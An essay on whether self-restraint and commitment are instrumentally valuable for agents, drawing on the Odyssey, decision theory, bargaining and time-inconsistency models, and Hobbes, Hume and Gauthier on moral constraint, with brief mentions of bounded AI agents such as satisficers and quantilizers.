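# Self-limitation and restraint in intelligent agents: is bounded action instrumentally valuable?

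## What restraint is and when it could pay

Restraint means doing less than one could in pursuit of a goal. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an organism, an organization or an AI system. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether restraint benefits the agent itself. A scene from Homer has long been the standard example in this debate.

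In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, translated into English prose by Samuel Butler in 1900, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens. The enchantress Circe has warned him what their song does to sailors. In LibreTexts' *Book XII*, another text of Butler's translation, she describes a heap of dead men's bones around the singers. Ulysses stops his crew's ears with wax, has them lash him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When the singing starts, he signals to the men to free him, but two of them add more rope and the ship gets through. Dickinson College Commentaries describes Circe's advice as giving him "a way of experiencing their power without penalty".

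The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes Ulysses's encounter with the Sirens as a two-step choice. He would most like to hear the Sirens unbound and then sail home. His second choice is to reach home after the humiliation of being tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island for good. A naive planner aims for the first outcome but ends up on the island, because the song changes what he wants. A sophisticated planner predicts this change, sees that the first outcome is out of reach, and has himself tied to the mast. Some philosophers agree that this was wise but deny that Ulysses is an exemplary agent, since one who could rely on his later self would have sailed home without being tied up.

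That objection applies beyond Ulysses. If restraint only repairs defects, a more capable agent should need less of it, and an agent without defects should need none. The question is whether bounded action helps an agent reach its own ends and last longer, or is a handicap that a capable agent would avoid.

### Four forms of restraint

An agent binds itself when it removes some of its own future options, or makes them harder or less attractive to take, so that it will not take them. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek reports a more exact definition from Jon Elster, a political theorist who wrote two books on the Ulysses case. In that definition, an agent commits itself if it acts at time 1 so that its alternatives at time 2 are a proper subset of those it would otherwise have had. Binding itself must also be easier than doing the preferred thing unaided at time 2, as it was easier for Ulysses to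 ask to be tied to the mast than to ignore the Sirens' song. Most cases are more ordinary. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* discusses the smoker who wants to quit and the person who thinks he ought to save for old age, both liable to put it off until tomorrow.

Forbearance means not using an option that remains available. Later in the same book of the *Odyssey*, the crew land on an island where the sun-god keeps his cattle, and Ulysses makes them swear not to kill any. Only this promise restrains them, and they keep it while the grain and wine last. But the wind strands them there for a month, the food runs out, and one of them argues that it is better to drown quickly than to starve slowly. They slaughter the best of the herd while Ulysses is asleep.

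Elster would not have expected much of that promise. According to Verbeek, Elster doubts that an agent can choose against its own preference, because he equates what an agent prefers with what it chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents a similar view, in which an agent's concern for honouring a commitment is already one of its preferences. On this reading, the crew held back while the oath and their fear of the god outweighed their hunger, and gave in when their hunger became stronger.

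A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that reaches a set level, rather than seeking the best one. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, the study of choice with limited information, time and computing power. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies it to AI agents. Such an agent generally cannot compute the best course over all possible futures, so it settles for one that looks adequate, and it must keep deciding how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on the decision itself. A quantilizer, a related kind of agent, ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by its utility function and picks at random from the top fraction of that distribution.

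Limiting side effects means avoiding changes to the world that the task does not require. For example, an electrician repairing a socket leaves the rest of the wiring alone. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how AI agents should choose, builds this into the scoring of actions. The agent chooses among all its options, including deferring and deliberately not acting. The theory leaves the scoring formula open, except that doing more than the task warrants must count as a loss, even when it looks like diligence.

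The forms overlap in practice. In *Limited AGI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes "taskishness", an AI's property of trying to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organization, which combines stopping at enough with a small footprint. One obstacle he names is that more power and intelligence are useful for so many ends (the thesis of instrumental convergence) that a designer would have to prevent an AI from pursuing them in many different places.

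### Whose limit, and whose benefit

Ulysses chose to be tied to the mast, but he imposed the wax on his rowers. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) applies this distinction between binding oneself and binding others to his own earlier work, which had treated constitutions as cases of a people binding itself. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view.

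A limit that someone imposes on an agent may benefit the person who imposes it without benefiting the agent. Yudkowsky suggests that almost any agent would want to build limits into a helper whose goals it could not fully trust, so even an agent that had no use for restraining itself could value restraint in a subordinate. Most of the limits that engineers put on AI systems are of this kind. When such a limit works, it benefits the engineers, but we need separate evidence to show that it also helped the system achieve more of its own goal.

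Restraint can also be valued either as an end or as a means. If someone values moderation for itself, as part of a good life, measuring its results cannot refute them. Restraint has instrumental value if it serves some further end, whatever that end is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tests for instrumental value by comparing two courses of action that start from the same situation, differ in one choice and follow the same rule afterwards. The choice has instrumental value if its course has the higher expected outcome by the standard in use. The paper also warns that even if successful histories often pass through some state, choosing to enter that state may not improve one's chances, because something else about those histories may explain their success. This warning applies to much of the evidence about restraint. For example, long-lived firms may be cautious because they are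 rich. An action that looks useful in an inaccurate model of the world may also fail outside it.

### Why more options should not hurt

The usual standard for "expected outcome" is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

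EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Without it, the walker either gets wet, which is worth 0, or stays dry with free hands, which is worth 10. The expected utility is therefore 5 with the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 without it. A maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, takes the umbrella.

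Now suppose somebody offers to lock away one of the walker's options. The baseline result is that accepting can't help, because the best option in a set is never better than the best option in a larger set that contains it. If every act in S is also in T, then the best act in S is in T too, so the best act in T must be at least as good. Locking away the option of going without the umbrella gains the walker nothing, and locking away the umbrella leaves the walker a point worse off.

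The loss can be larger if the walker can look at the sky before deciding and learn for certain whether it will rain. With both options open, the walker takes the umbrella if it will rain and leaves it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

| Options kept | Walker decides now | Walker looks at the sky first |
|---|---|---|
| Take or leave the umbrella | 5 | 7 |
| Take it only | 5 | 5 |
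| Leave it only | 4 | 4 |

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choosers for whom a set of options is always at least as good as any of its subsets, and for whom two sets together can be strictly better than either alone. He showed that we can represent such choosers as uncertain about their own future tastes. The walker's case has much the same structure, except that the uncertainty is about the weather.

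This matches the common-sense assumption that an additional option cannot make anyone worse off, because nobody has to take it. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a summary for students of an article by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, describes this assumption, which Dworkin himself thinks is false.

The result also applies to forms of restraint other than binding. An agent that refuses to consider acts with side effects chooses from a smaller set, and one that stops at the first adequate option may end up with the 4 when a 5 was available. The result holds for policies as well as single acts, because expected utility ranks both in the same way. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it may meet. Many AI systems learn their policies from reward, a single number for how good the behaviour was, as course notes from the Gureckis Lab explain. In reinforcement learning,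 the agent learns by acting, and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines the objective as receiving as much reward as possible along the way. That objective favours restraint only if someone writes restraint into the reward or it happens to earn more.

So a lone agent with the right goal, correct beliefs, stable preferences and free computation gains nothing by giving options up. This result assumes expected utility theory. A companion entry in the same encyclopedia, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Agents that follow some of the rival theories can be averse to having more choices later, or may even pay to avoid free evidence.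 But many decision theorists count that against the rivals, and the case for restraint would be weak if it rested on them alone. Cases where the result's conditions don't hold are more promising.

### When the result fails

Ulysses did not meet the condition of stable preferences. Suppose he values reaching home without being tied to the mast at 10, reaching home after being tied at 8, and stopping at the island at 0. If he stays unbound, he can sail on or stop. Having that choice would be worth 10 if his later self chose by these values, but the song will make his later self stop, so the choice is worth 0 to him now and being tied is worth 8. If he expected to give in only with probability p, staying unbound would be worth 10 × (1 − p), and binding himself would be better only if p were above one in five.

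It also matters whether computation is free. In a model by the economist Dean Spears, people consider only some of the items on a menu, and a longer menu can shrink the part they consider. Such a person can strictly prefer each of two menus to the two combined, whereas Kreps's choosers may strictly prefer the combined menu to either one alone.

Restraint can pay, then, under any of six conditions:

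- Other agents respond to what one can do: a shop whose staff cannot open the safe attracts fewer robbers.
- One's preferences will shift: a dieter who will want biscuits at ten at night does well not to buy any at noon.
- The goal or the estimates are wrong: a householder who takes the lowest of twenty quotes has often hired the builder who forgot to price the roof.
- Ruin is possible: a gambler who stakes everything on each favourable bet will sooner or later have nothing to stake.
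- Thinking is costly: *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* quotes a shoe salesman who learned never to show customers more than three pairs, because people who saw more could not decide.
- A shared resource can run out: boats that each land all the fish they can this year may find few next year.

Ruin and depletion differ slightly from the other cases. A lone maximizer whose utilities already reflect the loss of everything will turn down the dangerous bet because declining is the best of all its options, so it has no need to make the bet unavailable. A separate habit of restraint helps such an agent only if it misjudges the loss or if other agents are drawing on the same resource.

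The list also partly answers the worry that restraint only makes up for an agent's defects. A more capable agent would presumably have better estimates, and perhaps steadier preferences. But it would still live among other agents who respond to its powers, and its thinking would still take time and resources. It is harder to say how much restraint these remaining conditions justify, and theory alone may not settle it.

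### Effective and durable

Restraint can work in two senses, effectiveness and durability. Effectiveness is how much more of its goal the agent reaches by being restrained. Durability covers how long the agent keeps operating and whether its restraint lasts.

An agent can survive without achieving its goal, or achieve its goal and then perish. A ship that never leaves harbour will outlast most others but never reach Ithaca. Ulysses' crew ended their hunger by killing the cattle, but when they put to sea again a storm drowned them all. An agent may also survive by dropping its restraint, or keep its restraint and perish. The crew made this argument for breaking their oath, and it was not unreasonable given what they knew about their food. Ulysses' restraint at the mast was easier to maintain, because the rope had to hold only until the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens, when his men untied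 him.

An afternoon-long experiment can measure how much of a task a restrained agent completes, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether the agent would still hold back after a month without food.

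## How giving up options can pay in theory

The result that an extra option cannot hurt assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent can do. The economist Thomas Schelling dropped that assumption in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He considered bargains where more for one side means less for the other, and where each side gives way only if it believes that the other won't. In such cases, he wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

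In one of his examples, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying he won't pay more achieves little, because the seller knows he would still gain by paying $18,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

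### Promises that make a deal possible

The house buyer gains at the seller's expense, but binding oneself can also benefit both sides. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal right to be sued. No firm wants to be sued, but a firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts.

Economists study the same problem with a trust game. An investor has 10 and can give it to a responder, which triples it to 30. The responder then either keeps everything or splits it equally.

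| What happens | Investor gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps the 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Investor invests, responder keeps everything | 0 | 30 |
| Investor invests, responder splits | 15 | 15 |

Once the money has arrived, the responder prefers keeping all 30 to splitting it and getting 15. The investor foresees this and keeps the 10, so the responder ends up with 0. Now suppose the responder has already signed a contract that forces him to split. Investing brings the investor 15 instead of 10, so he invests, and the responder also gets 15. The responder is 15 better off because he gave up the option of keeping everything. Once the money has arrived, having more options is still at least as good for him as having fewer, but his options also determine whether the investor sends the money.

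A responder who could write his own contract would probably offer less than half. A promise to return 11 beats the investor's 10 and leaves the responder with 19. Binding makes the deal possible and also affects how the two sides divide the proceeds.

The contract helps the responder only if the investor knows about it. If it is secret, the investor still stays away, and if somebody invests by mistake, the responder gets 15 instead of 30. The contract must also be hard to undo, because a responder who could cancel it would do so as soon as the money came. And he must sign it before the investor decides. Schelling makes the same point about timing with threats. A person who hopes to escape a threat by being unreachable must leave town before the other side commits itself to the threat.

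Giving up a power can also protect an agent from threats. Schelling describes police officers who carry numbered tickets that nobody can erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer let the driver off, so the driver has no reason to threaten the officer. Yale similarly protected its instructors with a rule that stopped them from changing a course grade after recording it.

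The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), put a government in much the same position as the responder. Inflation that nobody expected can raise employment for a while, whereas inflation that everybody expected only raises prices. A simple loss function, easier than the algebra in their paper, is enough to show the problem:

L = π² − 4(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the inflation the public expected when it agreed on wages and prices, and the government wants to minimise L. Whatever the public expected, L is smallest when π = 2. The public can work this out, so it expects 2 per cent inflation and gets it, and the loss is 4 with no gain in employment. A government that had bound itself to zero inflation would also get no gain in employment, but its loss would be 0.

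Announcing zero inflation would not be enough. If the public believed the announcement, the government could then choose inflation of 2 and bring L down to 4 − 8 = −4. The public knows this, so it would not believe the announcement. The plan fails even though the government's preferences never change, because the public has to form its expectations before the government acts. Economists have used this argument to defend independent central banks.

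### Binding one's later self

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found a use for binding where there is only one person involved. His consumer plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period. Will he follow the plan if nothing unexpected happens? Strotz's answer is that he generally won't. At date τ the consumer judges a plan by

Φ = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u[C(t), t] dt

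where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility it gives at that date, and λ is the weight he puts on a date that lies t − τ away. As time passes the distances shrink, so the weights change, and the plan that looked best last month may no longer look best today. Strotz proved that the consumer will confirm his original plan at every later date only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that each further day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Shefrin (2025) gives an everyday example of what happens otherwise: people put a task off until tomorrow, and when tomorrow arrives they put it off again.

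Suppose an agent halves the value of every future reward, however distant, and can have either 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today it prefers the 10, because it values the 10 at 5 and the 6 at 3. Tomorrow its preference will reverse, because the 6 will be immediate and worth the full 6, while the 10 will still be worth 5. The agent will therefore take the 6 unless it can commit today to waiting for the 10.

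Impatience alone doesn't create this problem. An agent that halved a reward's value for each day of delay would value the 6 at 3 and the 10 at 2.5 today, and at 6 and 5 tomorrow. It cares less about the distant reward than the first agent does, but it prefers the 6 on both days, so it has no use for binding itself.

Strotz described two ways of dealing with the conflict. One is to bind oneself, which he called precommitment. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. To see the difference, suppose the agent that halves everything can also take 4 today and forgo the later rewards.

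| Agent | What it does | Value as seen today |
|---|---|---|
| Does not foresee its change of mind | Waits for the 10, then takes the 6 | 3 |
| Foresees it but cannot bind itself | Takes the 4 now | 4 |
| Binds itself | Waits and gets the 10 | 5 |

Foresight helps here, but the agent gets what it most wants only by binding itself. Strotz thought that people do this quite often, and sometimes pay for it. He had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used.

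The gain from 3 to 5 is measured by today's preferences. Tomorrow the bound agent would rather have the 6, and by tomorrow's preferences the binding leaves it 1 worse off. It is not obvious which preferences should count. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate until he dies and the next brother takes over, and he saw no neutral standpoint from which to say whose wishes matter most. As a practical rule, he suggested trusting a person's choices between future dates as long as none of those dates is close. That rule favours today's ranking of the 6 and the 10 over tomorrow's, because tomorrow the 6 is available immediately.

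### The cost in flexibility

Binding is less common than its usefulness might suggest. Strotz's explanation is that people are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also make sacrifices to keep their options open.

Suppose now that the early reward has probability p of being worth 20 instead of 6. The agent that has bound itself to wait still gets the 10, which is worth 5 today. The agent that has stayed free takes the early reward whether it is 6 or 20, and today that prospect is worth 3(1 − p) + 10p = 3 + 7p. Binding is therefore better only if p is below 2/7, or about 29%.

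A fine can work better than either a complete ban or complete freedom. Suppose the agent agrees to pay a fine of 2 if it takes the early reward. Tomorrow, an early reward of 6 will then be worth 4 to the agent and waiting will be worth 5, so it will wait. An early reward of 20 will be worth 18, so the agent will take it. Today, this arrangement is worth 5(1 − p) + 9p = 5 + 4p. That is more than a complete ban is worth if p is above zero, and more than complete freedom is worth if p is below two-thirds.

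Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, looked for the best arrangement of this kind in a model where a person divides income between spending now and saving for later. Before the choice, a shock θ, such as a leaking roof, determines how much present spending matters. In advance, the person would like to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where c is spending, k is saving, and U and W are the utilities they bring. When the time comes, temptation leads the person to maximize θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1. If an outsider could verify the shock, a contract could specify how much to spend in each case. But only the person observes it, so the arrangement can only remove some choices and leave the rest open.

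The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving that binds when the need to spend is large. A tempted person with need θ spends as much as an untempted person with need θ/β would. Suppose that needs range from 0.5 to 1.5 and that β is 0.8. A tempted person whose need exceeds 1.2 then wants to spend as if it were above 1.5. No one has a need that large, so refusing the extra spending loses nothing.

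How much freedom should remain depends on the strength of the temptation. If all needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, the formula in the paper gives these results:

- With β = 0.9, the minimum binds about 27% of the time.
- With β = 0.8, it binds half of the time.
- With β = 0.5, it always binds, and the person has no choice left.

A minimum alone is the best arrangement only if the probabilities of the shocks satisfy a certain condition, though Amador and colleagues show that many common distributions satisfy it, especially when temptation is mild. An ordinary account locked until the later period would then be enough to enforce the minimum. When the condition fails, more complicated schemes are better, possibly including some that waste money, as the fine does. Halac and Yared studied the same trade-off for a government that is tempted to overspend and whose shocks persist from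 one period to the next. They point out that no fiscal constitution can prescribe a policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be worth keeping.

### Temptation that the agent resists

Strotz's agent needs binding because it will otherwise give in. In 2001 the economists Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a different reason, at first for choices over two periods and later for an unlimited horizon. Their agent has consistent preferences over time, but resisting temptation is costly to it. It values a menu A at

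W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y both drawn from A

where u measures how well an option serves the agent's considered aims and v measures how tempting the option is. The value of a menu is thus the u of whatever the agent chooses, minus the effort of resisting the most tempting thing on offer.

For a dieter, suppose fruit has u = 5 and v = 0, while biscuits have u = 2 and v = 2. A cupboard with only fruit is worth 5, and one with only biscuits is worth 2. A cupboard with both is worth max(5, 4) − 2 = 3, because the dieter eats the fruit but resisting the biscuits subtracts 2. Kreps's choosers could never prefer the fruit-only cupboard to the one with both, because they always like a larger set at least as much.

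This weakens the objection that Ulysses would have needed no rope if he could have relied on his later self. The dieter can rely on himself completely, but he is still better off with no biscuits in the house. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to resist. If every option is equally tempting, the v terms cancel and the larger menu is never worse. When Amador and colleagues give their savers preferences of this type, a minimum level of saving is still part of the best arrangement.

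### Limits on memory

Limits can also help players who did not choose them, as Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985). In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

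If the players meet for exactly ten rounds and both know it, repetition doesn't help. In the tenth round neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player earns 10 in total, instead of the 30 each would have earned if both had always cooperated.

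Neyman replaced the players with automata, simple machines whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states. Suppose each has at most nine states and cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good, a rule that takes only two states. A player that defected in the tenth round alone would score 31 instead of 30. But while the other player keeps cooperating, a machine needs ten states to distinguish the tenth round from the earlier ones. With nine states, it can first defect no later than the ninth round, which yields only 8 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 29. Neither player can do better than cooperate, so cooperation lasts for all ten rounds.

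The limit makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium. The limit also has to apply to both players. If one could count to ten, that player would defect in the last round and collect the 31, so the only player to give up memory could not expect the same result.

### Renegotiation, races and resolve

Schelling noticed a weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party collects nothing at that price, so he might as well take the money. The bet has then only added another person to the negotiation. Schelling suggests making bets with many people, so that reaching them all becomes too expensive, or using an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

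How serious the problem is depends on who would have to agree to the release. In the trust game, only the investor could release the responder from his contract, and the investor has no reason to, because he would lose whatever the responder gained. The problem is much worse for threats. If a union threatens a costly strike and the employer refuses to give way, both then want a way to avoid the strike. Binding one's later self is somewhere in between. In the example with the 6 and the 10, tomorrow's agent would pay up to 1 to whoever could release it, so the arrangement works only if that person would refuse.

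Rivals may also race to commit first. Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final, so whoever says it first wins. But if the buyer and seller bargain by post, both may sign incompatible final offers before either letter arrives, and the sale fails.

Suppose the seller of the house would accept anything above $15,000 and ordinary bargaining would end at $17,500, a gain of $2,500 for each side. If only the buyer binds himself, to $16,000, he gains $4,000 and the seller gains $1,000. If only the seller binds himself, to $19,000, he gains $4,000 and the buyer gains $1,000. If both bind themselves, the sale falls through and neither gains anything. Each side therefore does better by binding himself as long as the chance that the other is doing the same is below 60%. If neither can see the other's move and both reason alike, each binds himself with probability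 0.6, and 36% of sales fall through. Each side then gains $1,600 on average, less than the $2,500 each would gain if neither could bind himself.

Schelling's partial answer is that fear of a stalemate discourages people from committing themselves, and that two sides who share this fear may agree to negotiate in secret so that neither can stake its public reputation. The danger of stalemate also comes mainly from commitments to incompatible demands, and promises like the responder's don't conflict in this way. If two responders competed to promise an investor a good return, they would only raise his share.

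A more basic objection is that a rational agent does not need ropes or bets to keep to a plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute agent chooses the plan with the best prospects and carries it out because it chose that plan, even when another action would look better if it reconsidered. David Gauthier's ethical theory relies on a similar disposition.

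If agents can do this, resolve is better than binding in the example with the uncertain early reward. A resolute agent could refuse the 6 and still accept the 20, for a value of 5 + 5p as seen from today. With p = 0.2 that is 6, compared with 5 for the agent that bound itself and 4.4 for the one that stayed free. Strotz would have denied that this is rational, since he held that it makes no sense to obey a plan because it used to be the best one. Elster similarly doubted whether an agent can choose against its own preference. But even if McClennen is right, his agent still restrains itself, through forbearance instead of binding.

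Resolve is less useful in dealings with other people because they can't see it. A responder who intends to keep the whole 30 will also claim to be resolute. Schelling describes a way to build trust when no contract is available. Two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did could split their gifts into many small instalments. Neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each can watch how the other behaves. An investor could similarly test a responder's resolve by handing over the 10 a little at a time.

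### How often the conditions hold

One sound example is enough to refute the claim that giving up options can never benefit an agent, and the models above supply several. The models don't show how common such situations are, because their results depend on the numbers assumed. For example, if the investor's 10 grew only to 18, an even split would return him 9, so he would keep his money even if the responder signed a contract to split.

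The two economists who started this literature were cautious about how often people can bind themselves. Schelling wrote that most ways of committing oneself are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available, and he regarded the question of who can commit, and how, as mainly empirical. Strotz also believed that binding was only occasionally feasible. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled seeing his ideas at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. This first-hand testimony is useful, but he had already warned in the original essay that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator has bound himself on purpose or by accident.

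The model of saving has a similar difficulty. Amador and colleagues explain that we can infer people's needs from their spending only if we already know how strong their temptation is. Somebody who spends heavily may need to fix a leaking roof or may have weak self-control, and we can't tell which from the spending alone.

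## Ethical arguments that restraint serves the agent

The responder in the trust game needed a contract because the investor could not tell whether he would keep his word. Moral philosophers have asked whether keeping his word would benefit him even if no contract bound him and he could safely break it. Some have argued that it would, which would give moral restraint instrumental value. Others defend restraint as right whether or not it benefits the agent.

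### The Foole and the knave

Hobbes (1651), in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, presents the sceptical case through a character called the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one may count as injustice. But he holds that each person must look after his own good, so it is reasonable for him to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. The Foole thinks this is clearest when breaking a covenant would win someone a kingdom, since that would put him beyond other people's power.

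Hobbes's reply concerns covenants where the other party has already performed, or where some power can make the promiser perform. Where neither side has any security, he thinks there is no valid covenant to break. He argues that we must judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a breach that looked ruinous was foolish even if luck made it profitable. A breach does look ruinous, because where no common power keeps the peace, nobody can defend himself without allies. A man who breaks his covenant and thinks this reasonable has shown his allies how he will treat them. They will keep him only by mistake, and he can't reasonably rely on that for his survival. A man who wins the kingdom by rebellion also teaches others to rebel against him.

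This argument holds that restraint is instrumentally valuable for survival. It depends on allies discovering the breach. Even a small risk of discovery may be too much when expulsion means death, but most people who cheat in a settled society risk far less.

A century later, Hume described a more careful cheat in the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that society could not survive without respect for property, but sees that a well-chosen dishonest act can add a lot to his fortune without noticeably harming society. He therefore treats honesty as a good general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions.

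Hume admits that he has little to offer anyone persuaded by the knave's case for cheating. One of his replies is that knaves overreach. They plan to cheat moderately and in secret, but then give in to a larger temptation and permanently lose their reputation. Suppose that a knave's reputation is worth 200 to him and that he can gain 5 by cheating. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of losing his reputation is below 2.5%. If he estimates that chance at 1% when it is really 4%, he expects to gain 3 but loses 3 on average. Hume's reply works against knaves who misjudge the risk in this way, but not against those who judge it accurately.

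Hume also replies that even a successful knave has given up peace of mind and a good opinion of himself for trinkets. This gives an agent a reason for restraint only if it values peace of mind or its own good opinion.

### Constrained maximization

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to answer the Foole without appealing to conscience. He compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer is willing to do its part in a joint plan that benefits everyone and divides the gains fairly, if it expects enough of the others to do the same.

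The case he cared about is the prisoner's dilemma, played once, with no contract and no later rounds. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 1/3 |

In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) simplifies the definition for such cases so that a constrained maximizer cooperates if and only if it expects more from cooperating than from mutual defection. Let x be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2x/3, which is more than the 1/3 from mutual defection if x is above one half. Defecting would be worth 1/3 + 2x/3, so whenever the constrained agent cooperates, it gives up exactly 1/3 in expected payoff. This is restraint in the full sense, because the agent doesn't recover this loss later through the other player's goodwill. The agent still protects itself by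 defecting against players it expects to defect.

An agent that keeps making this sacrifice can end up better off because it gets into deals that others don't. Suppose first that everyone's disposition is visible, and let r be the share of constrained agents in the population. A straightforward maximizer always gets 1/3, because nobody will cooperate with it. A constrained agent gets 2/3 from dealing with its own kind and 1/3 from dealing with the rest, or 1/3 + r/3 on average, so it does better than a maximizer whenever there are other constrained agents to deal with.

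Real people are harder to read. Gauthier called them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let p be the chance that two constrained agents who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained agent who meets a straightforward one fails to recognize it and is exploited. In every other meeting both players defect. The average payoffs are then:

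Constrained: r[2p/3 + (1 − p)/3] + (1 − r)(1 − q)/3 = 1/3 + [rp − (1 − r)q]/3

Straightforward: r[q + (1 − q)/3] + (1 − r)/3 = 1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint pays if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Moving the q terms to one side gives rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > (1 + r)/r

| Share of constrained agents (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 2 |

For example, suppose that constrained agents recognize each other 80% of the time and are exploited by 20% of the straightforward maximizers they meet. The ratio of these rates is 4, so constrained agents do better than straightforward maximizers only if they make up more than a third of the population. If they make up half, a constrained agent averages a payoff of 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer 0.40. Sugden reports in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier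 accepted that constraint would not benefit an agent in a world of Fooles. A few constrained agents scattered through such a world would lose by their constraint unless they dealt mainly with one another.

### Seeming honest

An obvious objection is that the best policy is to seem constrained without being so. If straightforward maximizers passed for constrained agents as often as constrained agents recognized each other, p would equal q. The ratio would then be 1 and, by the inequality, constraint would be the worse policy at every value of r.

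Gauthier replied that translucent people can't count on such a disguise, and that constrained agents have every reason to become good at detecting it. Being trustworthy may then be the easiest way to seem trustworthy. This is plausible for people who live close together and know each other well, but less so for strangers who meet once. Impostors also have every reason to get better at deceiving, and the argument doesn't show whether detection would keep up.

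Another difficulty is that the calculation treats r as fixed while one agent chooses a disposition, though the others are presumably choosing theirs too. Mintoff finds it inconsistent to treat other people's actions as open but their dispositions as settled. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case applies only to a single rational agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

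Suppose instead that two rational agents choose their dispositions knowing that they will meet. If the other agent chooses constraint, constraint is worth 1/3 + p/3 and straightforward maximization is worth 1/3 + 2q/3, so constraint is the better choice if p is more than twice q. If the other chooses straightforward maximization, constraint is worth only 1/3 − q/3, and straightforward maximization is the better choice. So when p is more than twice q, the outcome is stable whenever both agents choose the same disposition. Both would prefer that they both choose constraint, but neither can be sure that the other will take the risk.

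Even two constrained agents who recognize each other may not cooperate. Mintoff points out that if each cooperates only when it expects the other to, both can be left waiting for evidence that the other will cooperate. He discusses a solution from the philosopher Richmond Campbell, who suggested that agents look instead for readiness to return cooperation after the other player has moved first and cooperated. An agent can look for this trait without circular reasoning because the trait doesn't depend on guessing what the other expects.

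### Not aiming at the goal

If these problems can be fixed and the constrained disposition does benefit the agent, is it rational to keep a promise when breaking it would bring more? Darwall (2022) explains that Gauthier thought so. Gauthier held that constrained maximization is the correct theory of rational conduct as well as a beneficial one to believe.

Derek Parfit disagreed with this kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve the aims it gives people makes them achieve those aims less well. The theory that each person should pursue his own interest can easily be self-defeating in this way, but Parfit did not think this made it false, because it can imply that we should acquire other motives.

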